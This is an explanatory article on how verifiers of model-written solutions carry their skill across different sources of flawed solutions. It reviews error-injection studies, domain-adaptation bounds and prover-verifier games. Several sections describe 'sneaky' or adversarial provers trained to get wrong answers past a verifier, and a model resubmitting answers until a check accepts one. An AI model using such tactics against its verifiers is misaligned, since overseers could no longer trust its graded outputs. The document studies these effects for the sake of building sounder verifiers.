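# Transfer of verifier skill across different sources of flawed solutions

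## Four sources of flawed solutions and how transfer between them is measured

A verifier is a model that judges whether a proposed solution to a problem is correct. Developers of language models use verifiers to pick the best answer from many candidates and to provide reward when training the model that writes the answers. Most verifiers learn from example solutions, some of which have to be incorrect.

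Flawed solutions can come from a person who inserts a mistake into a correct solution, a program that does the same by rule, a model that simply got the problem wrong, or a model that learned to deceive. A verifier trained on one kind will often be used on another, and transfer is the extent to which its skill carries over. Transfer is hard to measure because a verifier can do worse on a new kind of mistake for reasons unrelated to its training.

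### Why verifiers need wrong solutions

*Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) sorts verifiers by what they inspect and what they produce. An outcome reward model scores only the final answer. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution. Other verifiers generate text, including the critic, which writes out the flaws it finds instead of giving only a score or verdict.

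The simplest verifier is a classifier trained to give correct solutions high scores and wrong ones low scores. If it saw only correct solutions, it could reach a perfect training score by accepting everything. A PRM has to learn which step went wrong, so failed solutions alone are not enough to train it. A critic needs flaws to describe, and whoever grades it needs to know which flaws are real to avoid giving a fluent description of a nonexistent flaw as much credit as a correct criticism.

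### One sum, wrong in four ways

The source of a flawed solution is the process that produced it. Suppose notebooks cost £4 each, an order of ten or more gets 25% off the whole order, and the problem is to find the cost of 12 notebooks. A correct solution has three steps: 12 × 4 = 48, 25% of 48 is 12, and 48 − 12 = 36.

A **planted bug** is a flaw that a person or model deliberately edits into a solution, usually of code. Here an editor might rewrite the middle step so that the discount covers only the two notebooks beyond the tenth, so the discount is 25% of £8, or £2, and the answer becomes £46. The arithmetic is correct, so a reader can find the flaw only by going back to the problem. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI paid contractors to plant bugs in model-written code and explain each one. For *Tricky²* (2026), a collection of buggy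 programs, a model was prompted to insert exactly one new bug from a fixed list of types and report the character positions of the change.

A **corrupted step** is a reasoning step that a rule or a program has made wrong, so its location is known exactly. A program might change a digit in the first line, giving 12 × 4 = 58, and recompute the rest, so that 25% of 58 is 14.50 and the answer is £43.50. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) corrupted long multiplications this way in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*. One of their rules adds a carry that should not be there, which turns 9872 + 86380 = 96252 into 106252. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, do the same to chains of logical deduction. For most error types, they use a symbolic prover to find and discard examples in which the altered conclusion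 still follows from the earlier steps. The equivalent in code is a mutant, a correct program in which a rule has changed something small, such as a comparison sign.

A **natural error** is a mistake by a model or person who was trying to be correct. For example, a model might compute 25% of 48, get 12, and give £12 as the price. Every line is true, but the answer is wrong because the solution stops one step early. An on-policy error is a natural error made by the model being trained or inspected. Natural errors differ from planted ones in being unintentional, even when a model produces both. *BugPilot* (2025), a method for generating software bugs, has a model add a feature to a codebase and collects cases where the new code unintentionally breaks existing tests.

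An **adversarial flaw** comes from a generator that someone trained or selected to get wrong solutions accepted. Such a generator might claim that taking 25% off 48 means dividing by 1.25, get 38.40, and then check that 38.40 × 1.25 = 48. The check's arithmetic is correct, so it appears to confirm the false premise. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) trains a generator to produce reasoning errors that fool a PRM while the PRM learns to detect them. Related work calls the model that writes for the verifier a prover. A helpful prover earns reward for correct solutions, while a sneaky prover earns it for convincing wrong ones.

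### What each source costs and what it gives

| | Planted bug | Corrupted step | Natural error | Adversarial flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | An editor's time, or a model call | Very low once the rules exist | Cheap to generate, dear to label | A second model to train, plus labels |
| Certainty of the label | High | High, if a program checks the change | As good as the tests, answer key or annotators | As good as the answer key |
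| Location of the flaw | Known | Known exactly | Unknown until somebody finds it | Usually unknown |
| Difficulty | Depends on the editor | Often low | Mixed | High for the verifier it was trained to fool |
| Likeness to what the verifier meets in use | Disputed | Low to moderate | High, above all for on-policy errors | High where a model gains by passing the check |

Planting flaws and corrupting solutions are attractive methods because whoever makes the flaw knows where it is. Natural errors have to be found and labelled, which takes a lot of work. In *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*, Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024) first had to design tasks on which people could agree about what counts as an error, and 14 experts then spent 90 hours labelling 900 model responses. OpenAI's contractors took a median of about fifty minutes to review one piece of code. *Tricky²* acknowledges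 that natural model faults would be more realistic but says that collecting them at scale is infeasible.

A cheaper way to label natural errors in step-by-step reasoning is to have a model finish the solution several times from a given step, and mark the step as correct if any attempt reaches the right answer. But the label depends on the model doing the finishing. A strong model can recover from a bad step, which gets the step marked as correct, and a good step can be marked as wrong because a weak model fails to finish the solution. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) argues that such policy-dependent labeling errors are unavoidable with this method.

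Labels that come from running the code can also be wrong. For *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) collected hardware designs that failed their tests, most of them written by language models, and asked 12 models to review them. Six of the 120 "buggy" designs were equivalent to the correct version and had failed because of quirks in the simulator. Those six accounted for half of the bugs that the reviewers seemed to have missed.

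The sources disagree about how closely planted mistakes resemble natural ones. Kamoi and colleagues argue that artificial mistakes are unsuitable for evaluating error detection in realistic settings, and *BugPilot* makes a similar complaint about bugs that come from hand-written rules or from a model's rewriting of existing functions. *WitnessGym* (2026), which injects bugs into real software projects, reports that its bugs were hard to tell from historical ones in blinded comparisons. Both views can be right, since the resemblance depends largely on how the mistakes are planted. A crude method leaves a tell, a surface feature that reveals where a solution came from and so lets a verifier score well without checking anything. The £43.50 in the notebook example is a small tell, because a 25% discount on 12 items at whole-pound prices should not produce pennies.

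Natural errors go out of date. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors during reinforcement learning, concludes that those errors shift as the model in training improves. It recommends measuring verifiers on that model's own outputs and also probing them adversarially.

### Recall, false alarms and precision

Recall is the share of flawed solutions, or of known flaws, that the verifier catches. The false alarm rate is the share of correct solutions that it flags as wrong. Precision is the share of its flags that point to real flaws.

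A verifier that flags 90 of 100 wrong solutions and 20 of 100 correct ones has a recall of 90%, a false alarm rate of 20%, and a precision of 82% (90 out of 110). If the same verifier reads 100 wrong solutions and 900 correct ones, with its recall and false alarm rate unchanged, it flags 90 wrong solutions and 180 correct ones, and its precision drops to a third. Precision therefore depends on the mix of solutions as well as on the verifier, so comparisons between test sets with different mixes should not rely on it.

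Recall alone is no safer. In Mahmud's test, the older OpenAI model GPT-4.1 missed only 1.8% of the buggy designs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 without extended thinking missed 3.5%. But GPT-4.1 also rejected 59% of the correct designs, compared with 1.8% for Haiku. A reviewer that rejects most designs will catch most bugs. A reviewer may also flag buggy designs for the wrong reasons. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the buggy designs but correctly explained the defect in only 41%. A critic's recall should therefore count only the flaws it identifies correctly.

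### Reading a transfer matrix

A transfer matrix is a table of verifier performance with training sources as rows and test sources as columns. The numbers below are invented recall values for two verifiers that started from the same model, were trained on the same amount of data and have the same false alarm rate.

| Invented recall figures | Tested on planted bugs | Tested on natural errors |
|---|---|---|
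| Trained on planted bugs | 90% | 60% |
| Trained on natural errors | 84% | 65% |

Anyone who has only the top row sees a fall from 90% to 60% and will be tempted to say that training on planted bugs cost 30 points. The bottom row corrects this. A verifier that trained on natural errors, the right source for the job, still catches only 65% of them. The fall splits into two parts:

90 − 60 = (90 − 65) + (65 − 60) = 25 + 5

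Only the 5 points come from training on the wrong source. The other 25 arise because the natural set is harder, so changing the training source would not recover them. The 84% also supports this, because even the verifier that never trained on planted bugs does better on them than on natural errors. Comparing results down a column shows the effect of the training source, because the test set stays fixed. Comparing along a row mixes the difficulty of the test set with the mismatch between training and test sources.

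*Domain Adaptation for Large-Scale Sentiment Classification* (Glorot, Bordes and Bengio, 2011) used the same calculation for classifiers trained on reviews of one type of product and tested on another. It defines transfer loss as the error of the classifier trained on the other product type minus the error of a baseline trained on the target type. In the invented case, that is 40% − 35% = 5 points. Glorot and colleagues also warn against averaging these differences over test sets of very different difficulty. They suggest using the ratio of the two errors instead, which here is 40/35, or about 1.14.

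*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) splits a drop in performance into three parts: more of the hard cases that training already contained, a changed relationship between input and label, and cases that training rarely or never contained. The second part can apply to verifiers even though a wrong sum is wrong whoever wrote it, because the method also works on features of the input, and a feature's relationship to the label can change. For example, if odd pennies signal an error among corrupted sums but not among natural ones, a verifier that relies on them will fail when it moves from one to the other. Reweighting the existing data may help with familiar hard cases, while unfamiliar cases call for new examples.

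### Two controls, and a real case that lacks one

A fair comparison therefore needs a verifier trained on the target source, to show how well a verifier could do there, and both verifiers need the same false alarm rate. A scoring verifier flags every solution that scores below a threshold, so raising the threshold tends to increase both recall and false alarms. Suppose the natural-trained verifier above had been allowed twice as many false alarms as the one trained on planted bugs, and had reached 75% recall as a result. The apparent loss in recall from training on planted bugs would have tripled, from 5 points to 15, with no change in what either verifier had learned. To prevent this, the thresholds should be set so that both verifiers flag the same share of the same correct solutions before their recall is compared.

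Flaws from one source can be harder to catch than flaws from another, even without special training. On 42 hardware designs for which Mahmud had both a natural bug and a mutant, 12 reviewers, none of whom Mahmud had trained on either source, together missed 28 of 504 natural bugs and 9 of 504 mutants. They rejected the correct versions about equally often, 22% and 21% of the time. In contrast, the OpenAI team found that its inserted bugs were harder for people to spot than the natural bugs it had on file.

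*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (Mohsin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports one row of a real transfer matrix. The verifier is a coding model that writes a test for a proposed repair and rejects the repair if the test fails. It was trained with reinforcement learning to write tests that expose wrong repairs, many of which were mutants. The figures are the share of wrong repairs it rejected.

| Wrong repairs used in the test | Before training | After training |
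|---|---|---|
| Mutants from familiar rules | 72% | 91% |
| Mutants from held-out rules | 64% | 84% |
| Mutants from a model excluded from training | 58% | 79% |
| Natural wrong repairs from independent systems | 51% | 74% |

Mohsin and colleagues attribute the fall from 91% to 74% to distance from the training data, because the underlying software issues were the same throughout. But the experiment did not hold the difficulty of the wrong repairs fixed. The untrained model's score also fell, from 72% to 51%, even though it had not been trained on mutants, so difficulty could account for most or all of the fall. A changing false alarm rate does not explain it, because the trained verifier accepted between 76% and 80% of correct alternatives in every row. The experiment did not include a verifier trained only on natural wrong repairs, so we cannot tell how far 74% is from the best available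 result. The training also included some failed repairs by the same model, so natural errors were not entirely new to the verifier.

### Errors that nobody noticed

Even a complete matrix has a gap in its natural column, because an error enters a test set only after a person or a test has noticed it. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge this about their own natural set, whose bugs had been "already caught by a person once". *Model See, Model Do?* (2026) points out that bugs mined from software projects also got past unit tests and perhaps code review, so the most obvious mistakes are missing too.

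The effect on recall can be large. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model makes 100 errors and reviewers notice 60. A verifier catches 54 of those 60 but only 10 of the 40 that reviewers missed. Its recall is 90% on a test set of the noticed errors but 64% over all the errors, and the gap can't be detected from the test set alone. Checking every output against an answer key, instead of waiting for complaints, adds many of the missed errors, but it still passes solutions that reach the right number by bad reasoning. Planted bugs and corrupted steps avoid this selection problem because whoever introduced the flaw can count it even if nobody else finds it.

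## What theory says about transfer from one source to another

A verifier's miss rate (the share of flawed solutions it accepts, or one minus its recall) can rise when the source of flawed solutions changes, but overlap between the two sources limits the rise. If no flawed solution is more than C times as likely under the test source as under the training source, the verifier's miss rate on the test source is at most C times its miss rate on the training source.

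### Why the ratio limits the miss rate

Write P(x) for the probability that the training source produces the flawed solution x, and Q(x) for the probability that the test source does. The verifier wrongly accepts some set of flawed solutions. Its miss rate on each source is the total probability of that set under that source. Since Q(x) is never more than C × P(x), adding up over the set gives

miss rate on test source = sum of Q(x) ≤ C × sum of P(x) = C × miss rate on training source

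With a miss rate of 2% and C = 10, the verifier could miss up to 20% of the flaws from the new source. Suppose the verifier misses every solution that stops one step early, like the £12 answer to the notebook problem, but catches all other flaws. If these solutions make up 2% of the flawed solutions in training and 20% in the test, the miss rate rises from 2% to 20%. If they were equally common in both sources, it would stay at 2%.

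The 2% must be the true miss rate. A verifier that misses 2% of flaws has about a 5% chance of catching every flaw in a sample of 150, so a perfect score on a small test doesn't rule out a 20% miss rate on another source.

A flaw type that never occurs in training has P(x) = 0, so no finite C covers it. The verifier may still catch such flaws, but the bound doesn't guarantee it. *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift* (2018) derives a similar bound on a classifier's overall error and also requires the training distribution to cover everything in the test distribution. *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) notes that the ratio may have no upper limit in practice.

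One remedy is to add a separate term for test cases that the training source cannot produce, as *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) does. If 3% of the test flaws are of this kind and C = 10 holds for the rest, the limit is 20% + 3% = 23%.

### Matching the flaws is not enough

In this calculation, x is everything the verifier reads: the problem, the earlier steps and the flaw. Two sources can contain the same mistakes in the same proportions and still have a large C, because the mistakes appear in different contexts. For example, a program might insert a wrong carry into a tidy textbook solution, while a model might make the same wrong carry after a page of false starts.

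Small differences between sources multiply over the steps of a solution. If each of ten earlier steps is 1.5 times as likely under the test source, given the steps before it, the whole solution is 1.5 to the power of 10, or about 58, times as likely. A 2% miss rate on the training source then guarantees nothing about the test source, because the upper bound, 58 × 2%, is more than 100%. Wu and colleagues injected errors that covered nearly all the kinds their model made on its own, and the skill still transferred poorly.

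For long solutions, the ratio between the probabilities of the same exact text under the two sources will often be enormous. *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* describes a way to relax this ratio by comparing the probabilities of larger groups of inputs. A group might be all five-digit sums with a wrong carry. But this limits the miss rate only if the verifier misses the same share of each group under both sources, which is part of what a transfer experiment has to establish.

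### How a tell produces a high score

Odd pennies, the tell in the notebook example, show how large the effect can be. Suppose 95% of the corrupted solutions to a set of shopping problems contain them, and none of the correct solutions do. A verifier that flags every solution with odd pennies has 95% recall and no false alarms. Its recall on natural errors is only 2% if 2% of those errors contain odd pennies.

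The ratio bound allows for this collapse. Flaws without odd pennies make up 5% of the training source and 98% of the test source, so C is at least 19.6, and a 5% miss rate on the training source could rise to 19.6 × 5% = 98% on the test source. If every training flaw had odd pennies and no natural error did, recall would fall from 100% to zero, and no finite C would exist.

Training does little to prevent this, because looking for pennies scores almost as well as checking the arithmetic and is easier to learn. A test set from the same source cannot reveal the problem, because it contains the same clue.

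Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, tested whether solutions to school mathematics problems revealed which of two provers, one helpful and one sneaky, had written them. The helpful prover's solutions were mostly correct and the sneaky prover's mostly wrong, so a verifier could do well by recognising the author. The researchers trained a very small model to guess the author. By the end of the first round of training, it could separate the two provers almost perfectly, but in the last round it did about as well as chance. With a different reward, the provers remained easy to separate throughout, and the verifier did not become consistently harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a verifier learns little about correctness from solutions with such obvious differences in style.

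### The classical bound for a change of domain

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, limit the damage by adding terms instead of multiplying. Their result covers every classifier in a given class, such as all the verifiers that one network could become. Leaving out a term for sampling error, it is

error on test source ≤ error on training source + ½d + λ

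Error is the share of all solutions, correct and flawed, that the verifier misjudges. The term ½d is the largest difference, over all pairs of verifiers in the class, between how often the pair disagrees on one source and how often it disagrees on the other. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of errors on the two sources that any single verifier in the class can achieve.

The proof compares the trained verifier with a reference verifier, the one that achieves λ. On the test source, the trained verifier can only be wrong where the reference verifier is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement differs by at most ½d between the two sources. On the training source, they can only disagree where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these up gives the bound. With a training error of 3%, a ½d of 10 points and a λ of 2%, the test error is at most 15%.

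If λ is large, no verifier in the class does well on both sources. This can happen because the verifiers are too weak, or because the labels follow different standards. For example, a solution that reaches the right number by bad reasoning matches the answer key, but an annotator who checks each step rejects it. More training on answer-key labels will not teach a verifier the annotator's standard.

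The divergence d is easier to investigate, because nobody has to label solutions as correct or flawed. Ben-David and colleagues train a classifier to tell which source each example came from. If a classifier of the relevant type mislabels 20% of the examples from each source, d is at least 2 × (1 − 0.2 − 0.2) = 1.2, which adds 60 percentage points to the bound. Any two sources with recognisably different styles will therefore make the bound useless. Transfer can still succeed in such cases, because a change in style doesn't affect a verifier that ignores style. The bound is large because it has to allow for the worst pair of verifiers in the class, including ones that training would never produce.

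Adding examples from the test source reduces the penalty. If training gives them weight α and the original source weight 1 − α, the weighted error differs from the test error by at most (1 − α) × (½d + λ). In the example above, equal weights cut this bound from 12 points to 6. But putting a heavy weight on a few examples makes the learned verifier more sensitive to chance variation in those examples.

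### When flaws are rare

A useless verifier can meet a limit on overall error. If 1% of solutions are flawed, a verifier that accepts everything has an error of only 1% but misses every flaw. The ratio bound avoids this problem by limiting only misses, so it doesn't limit false alarms. Limiting false alarms requires a second ratio, which compares how likely each correct solution is in the two settings. If no correct solution is more than four times as likely in the new setting as in the old one, a 5% false alarm rate could rise to 20%.

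As the earlier example of precision showed, a lower base rate (the share of solutions that are flawed) reduces precision even when recall and the false alarm rate stay the same. The fall is far steeper when flaws are very rare. Take a verifier with 90% recall and a 5% false alarm rate, and give it 10,000 solutions:

| Flawed solutions | Flaws caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (half) | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
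| 100 (1%) | 90 | 495 | 15% |

At the lower base rate, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9% for half of the flags to be right. Flaws are often far more common in training sets than in use. Kirchner and colleagues, for instance, trained on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. The rarity of flaws in real repositories is one reason to expect a bug detector to have low precision there after being tested on a balanced set.

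### When the source reacts to the verifier

So far the test source has been fixed, but a model that gets feedback from a verifier can change what it produces. A model that cannot solve a problem might keep submitting wrong answers until the verifier accepts one. If the verifier has a 2% chance of accepting each wrong answer, independently of the others, it has a 64% chance of accepting at least one within 50 attempts.

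An adversarial generator can raise the miss rate further by producing only the flaws that the verifier misses. If those flaws made up 2% of the flaws in the training source, each is now 50 times as likely as it was there. The ratio bound on the miss rate is then 50 × 2% = 100%, which equals the verifier's actual miss rate.

Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025) build their theory around this problem in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Their "simple verifier" has a guarantee only for solutions from the distribution it was trained on. This guarantee requires few labelled solutions. If one of a million candidate verifiers is perfect, about 840 are enough to find one with an error of at most 2%, with 95% confidence. But when a model revises a step that the verifier rejected, the revised solution no longer comes from that distribution, so the guarantee doesn't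 apply to it.

A trustable verifier, in their terms, rejects every wrong solution to most problems, whatever produced it. Training one requires a trusted reasoner to supply all the correct solutions to each training problem. At each step, the method then generates every possible departure from these solutions and labels it as an error. Any wrong solution must depart from the correct ones at some step, and that step is among these examples. A verifier that classifies all the examples for a problem correctly will therefore reject every wrong solution to that problem.

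This method trains on every possible corruption of each step, and it needs no more problems than the simple verifier needed solutions. But each problem requires many corruptions. One correct solution with ten steps, and 1,000 possible statements at each step, would give 9,990 corruptions. In ordinary language, there are far too many possible statements to list. The verifier will also reject valid solutions that the trusted reasoner did not supply.

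Where problems have too many correct solutions to list, Balcan and colleagues use a stricter rule, which accepts a solution only if every candidate verifier that fits the training data would accept it. As long as the candidates include a perfect verifier, this rule never accepts a wrong solution, even though it trains only on correct ones. However, the number of examples needed can grow in proportion to the number of candidates rather than its logarithm. For a million candidates, that can mean a term of about a million instead of about 14.

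### Completeness and soundness

Computer scientists who study proofs distinguish completeness, which is accepting what is right, from soundness, which is rejecting what is wrong. In Kirchner and colleagues' version, completeness means that the helpful prover gives a correct solution to every problem and the verifier accepts it. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that any prover in a given class could produce.

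Soundness is a claim about all sources in the class, while completeness concerns one prover. A 2% miss rate on one source, or on each of ten sources, therefore does not establish soundness. Even a verifier that accepts only one wrong solution in a million is unsound if some prover in the class can find that solution. Completeness is also needed, because a verifier that rejects everything is perfectly sound.

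In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) object that this definition of completeness mixes the prover's ability with the verifier's. They require only that the verifier accept the prover's correct solutions, so the verifier can be complete even if the prover fails at some problems. They also define soundness over all possible wrong solutions, without reference to a class of provers.

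### A game whose equilibrium is a sound verifier

Theorem 1 of Kirchner and colleagues connects these properties to a game. The verifier incurs a loss whenever its score differs from the true label, which is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. Half of the solutions it scores come from the helpful prover and half from the sneaky one. A prover gets a higher reward for any solution that fits its role (correct for the helpful prover, wrong for the sneaky one) than for any that does not. Among solutions that fit, its reward rises with the verifier's score.

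The verifier commits to its strategy first, and each prover then makes its best response. If the verifier chose with those responses in mind and no player can gain by changing strategy, the result is a verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium. According to the theorem, when provers can use any fixed rule that assigns a solution to each problem, reaching such an equilibrium is necessary and sufficient for completeness and soundness.

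If the verifier is complete and sound, it makes no errors, so it cannot improve. The helpful prover already has the highest possible reward, and the sneaky prover cannot score above zero with any wrong solution.

For the other direction, the verifier could always choose to be a perfect classifier, which would bring its loss to zero whatever the provers did, so its loss at equilibrium must be zero. Suppose that at equilibrium it still gives a score of 0.3 to the false £38.40 solution to the notebook problem. If the sneaky prover is using a wrong solution that scores zero, it would gain by switching to the £38.40 solution, so this is not an equilibrium. If it is already using the £38.40 solution, the verifier's loss is not zero. The same contradiction rules out a score above zero for any wrong solution. Completeness follows because the helpful prover would replace any wrong solution with a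 correct one, and a verifier with zero loss must give that solution full marks.

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) showed that the order of moves is essential in an earlier version of the game with yes-or-no questions. If the prover commits first, its best strategy is to send messages that carry no information about the answer. If the verifier sees the question before it chooses a strategy, it can choose to give the right answer to that question, and never learns to check anything. If both commit at once, they can get stuck in an equilibrium where the verifier ignores the prover.

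Trained language models break several of the theorem's conditions:

| Condition in the theorem | Trained language models |
|---|---|
| Provers can give any solution to any problem | A model can represent only some of the possible rules, and it samples its solutions at random |
| A perfect verifier is available | A small verifier may be unable to check some solutions |
| Provers always find their best response | Reinforcement learning may stop at a response that is only locally good |
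| The verifier plans for the provers' response | The verifier learns from solutions that earlier provers have already written |
| A solution that fits the prover's role always earns more than one that does not | The reward that worked best for Kirchner and colleagues sometimes reverses this, because it gives a flat penalty to any solution with a below-average score |
| The loss covers every problem that can occur | Training uses a finite sample of problems |

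The limit on what provers can produce matters most for transfer. If the sneaky prover cannot write a particular wrong solution, the game does not reward the verifier for rejecting it, but a person, a program or a different model might still write it. Kirchner and colleagues accept part of this limit by defining soundness only against provers from the same model family as the helpful one. They cannot test every prover even within that family, so they compare how well verifiers withstand a few attacks.

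## Training on corrupted steps and testing on a model's own errors

Wu and colleagues trained three small language models to catch errors that a program had inserted into worked solutions, then tested them on errors that similar models had made themselves. On Sudoku puzzles, one model recognised 94% of the inserted errors but only 8% of the model-made ones. In multiplication, the program could reproduce nearly every error in a sample of model-made ones, but the trained models still recognised a smaller share of model-made errors than of inserted ones, in one case 20% compared with 83%.

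The method comes from self-driving cars. A driving model that has seen only good driving has learned little about how to return to the middle of the lane after it drifts. Developers of one such system shifted the camera view at random during training and taught the model to steer back. Wu and colleagues wanted to know whether training on inserted errors could similarly teach a language model to recover from its own mistakes, without the expense of reinforcement learning.

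### How the models learned to correct errors

Wu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-1B, and trained two versions of each model for each task. The clean version trained only on correct solutions. For the error-trained version, 80% of the training solutions were correct and the other 20% contained one to four errors inserted at random steps.

Each inserted error replaced a correct step with three lines: the wrong step, the words "Ah! I made a mistake", and the correct step. Language models learn by predicting text, so ordinary training on these solutions would also have taught them to write the wrong step. To prevent this, Wu and colleagues left that step out of the loss, the measure of prediction error that training reduces. The models could still read the wrong step, but they learned to write only the two lines that followed it.

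The multiplication problems used random four-digit numbers. After inspecting the mistakes of two fine-tuned models, Wu and colleagues wrote rules for six types of error:

| Inserted error | Share in addition steps | Share in other steps |
|---|---|---|
| Add a false carry or drop a real one | 50% | none |
| Add a random number from −10 to 10 | 2.5% | 5% |
| Add a random number from −100 to 100 | 2.5% | 5% |
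| Replace one digit with any other | 12.5% | 25% |
| Replace one digit with another within two of it | 12.5% | 25% |
| Replace two neighbouring digits | 20% | 40% |

They chose these shares by trying to maximise the final accuracy of a model that they held out from the main experiment.

The Sudoku puzzles used a 4 × 4 grid. Every correct solution used only forced moves, which fill a cell that has one possible digit left. Half of the inserted errors were illegal moves, and the other half filled a cell whose digit was not yet forced. When Wu and colleagues inserted only illegal moves, the models did not learn to correct errors.

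### Cutting a solution off after its first error

Wu and colleagues tested the error-trained model by having it continue a solution cut off just after the first wrong step. They counted the error as recognised if the model's next line flagged a mistake, and as corrected if the line after that was right. They did not count errors that the model flagged several steps later.

Some of the wrong solutions came from the program that inserts errors, and others from the clean version of the model under test. Wu and colleagues call the clean version's natural errors on-policy, but strictly they are not the tested model's own, because the two versions were trained differently. The versions share a base model and learned from similar correct solutions, so they probably share many weaknesses.

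| Model and task | Measure | Inserted errors | Clean twin's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | Recognised | 100% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | Corrected | 99% | 40% |
| gemma-3, multiplication | Recognised | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | Recognised | 94% | 8% |

Recognition held up reasonably well only for Qwen2.5 on multiplication. Making the three models' output more random did not close the gap for any of them on that task.

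The training also did little to improve the models' answers. Accuracy on multiplication rose by less than 5%. On Sudoku, it rose by about 10% for Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2 and not at all for gemma-3. The Sudoku gains may not come from self-correction, since Qwen2.5 recognised so few of its twin's errors there. Practice at telling right moves from wrong ones may have helped it avoid some errors.

### Why near-complete coverage was not enough

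Wu and colleagues used multiplication to test one obvious explanation, that the inserted errors were the wrong kind. They collected 100 solutions in which the clean version had made a calculation error, and had the program generate 10,000 wrong versions of the next step from the point just before each error. These included the model's exact wrong step for 95.3% of Qwen2.5's errors, 96.0% of Llama-3.2's and 99.0% of gemma-3's.

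This result is weaker than it sounds. If the program had only a 1 in 3,000 chance of producing a particular error on each attempt, the error would still appear at least once in 10,000 attempts about 96% of the time, but the model would rarely see it in training. Coverage shows only that the ratio in the earlier bound is finite, which still allows a large drop.

The program gave the exact wrong step a probability above 15% for about 70% of Qwen2.5's errors, but only about 30% of gemma-3's. Qwen2.5's recognition also fell less, from 100% to 78%, while gemma-3's fell from 83% to 20%. Two models are too few to establish a pattern, and Qwen2.5 was much better at multiplication to begin with. Still, the comparison suggests that matching how often each error occurs may matter even when the program can produce nearly all of them.

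Wu and colleagues attribute the failure to context, since a model makes particular errors in particular places, while the program chooses places at random. For example, suppose a model gets one addition in 100 wrong and makes the same mistake whenever it meets that sum. If it checks steps by redoing the sums and comparing results, it will catch at least 99% of errors inserted at random, because it can do the other 99 sums. When it checks its own error, it gets the same wrong result again. Its recall on its own errors is therefore zero, even if the program can produce every wrong answer that the model would.

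When Qwen2.5 failed to correct one of its twin's multiplication errors, it repeated the original wrong step 25% of the time. Wu and colleagues suggest that the wrong step is still the model's most likely output. But redoing the calculation can't fully explain these results, because Qwen2.5 recognised 78% of the errors and corrected only 40%. Wu and colleagues speculate that the model learns separate mechanisms for calculating a step and for checking it, and that the calculating mechanism cannot use the checking one.

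If shared weaknesses are the main cause, the same corrupted steps might work better for a verifier built on a different model, which would get different sums wrong. The experiment did not include such a verifier, nor did it separate the content of an error from its location. A further test could do so by inserting the twin's typical wrong answers at steps that the tested model can do, and random wrong answers at steps that it cannot.

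### Whether checking was simply too hard

Wu and colleagues first suspected a different problem. Checking a line of long multiplication is about as hard as working it out, so a model that cannot do the multiplication may be unable to spot the error. They use the term "solver-verifier gap" for the difference in difficulty between producing a step and checking it. They added Sudoku because finding the next move requires a search, while checking a move only requires comparing it with the other digits in its row, column and block.

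On Sudoku, Qwen2.5's recognition fell from 94% to 8%. The skill should have carried over better there if a small gap had been the main obstacle. Easier checking may still have helped accuracy, since Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2 improved more on Sudoku than on multiplication, as Wu and colleagues point out.

Some of the errors in the Sudoku test, however, were legal moves into cells whose digit was not yet forced. To catch one, a model has to work out how many digits could still go in the cell, which is also how it would find a forced move. The advantage of checking over solving is therefore much smaller for these errors than for illegal moves.

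Wu and colleagues also measured coverage only for multiplication, so the inserted Sudoku errors may have been a poor match for the natural ones. The steps before the error may have differed too. Long multiplication follows a fixed order, but a Sudoku puzzle can have several forced moves at once, and a model may make them in a different order from the program. The fall from 94% to 8% is the largest in the experiment and the hardest to explain.

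### What the experiment leaves open

No model in the experiment trained on natural errors, so the transfer matrix has only its top row. We therefore can't tell how much of gemma-3's fall from 83% to 20% came from training on corrupted steps, because a 1-billion-parameter model might recognise few natural errors whatever it trained on.

Wu and colleagues say that training on a model's own errors would require an efficient and accurate verifier to label them, and that they aimed to avoid reinforcement learning. But a program can check each step in these two tasks, and they already used one to find the first error in the clean version's solutions. They could have used the same program to label more of those solutions for training, with the correct step as the repair. This would have been ordinary supervised training, and it would have supplied the missing row.

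The models also had a harder job than most verifiers because they had to interrupt a solution they were still writing, whereas a separate verifier is asked to judge a finished one. A model that continues past an error might still reject the same solution if asked to judge it. The scoring also did not penalise models for announcing mistakes after correct steps, so the recognition rates have no accompanying false alarm rate.

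Wu and colleagues briefly tried having language models write the errors instead. The models often wrote that they were making a mistake, which made the error easy to detect, or made errors that looked implausible. Careful prompting might fix this, but Wu and colleagues expected that work to resemble designing another error-inserting program.

### Labels that stayed accurate on natural errors

Kim, Falet and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning*, report much better results on natural errors after developing their method mainly on corrupted steps. However, their main method uses a language model prompted with only a handful of examples, rather than a trained verifier. Given a question, its correct answer and a chain of reasoning, the method searches for the true-or-false labels to which the model assigns the highest joint probability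 with the correct answer. It starts from a quick guess, flips one label at a time, and tends to keep the flips that raise this probability.

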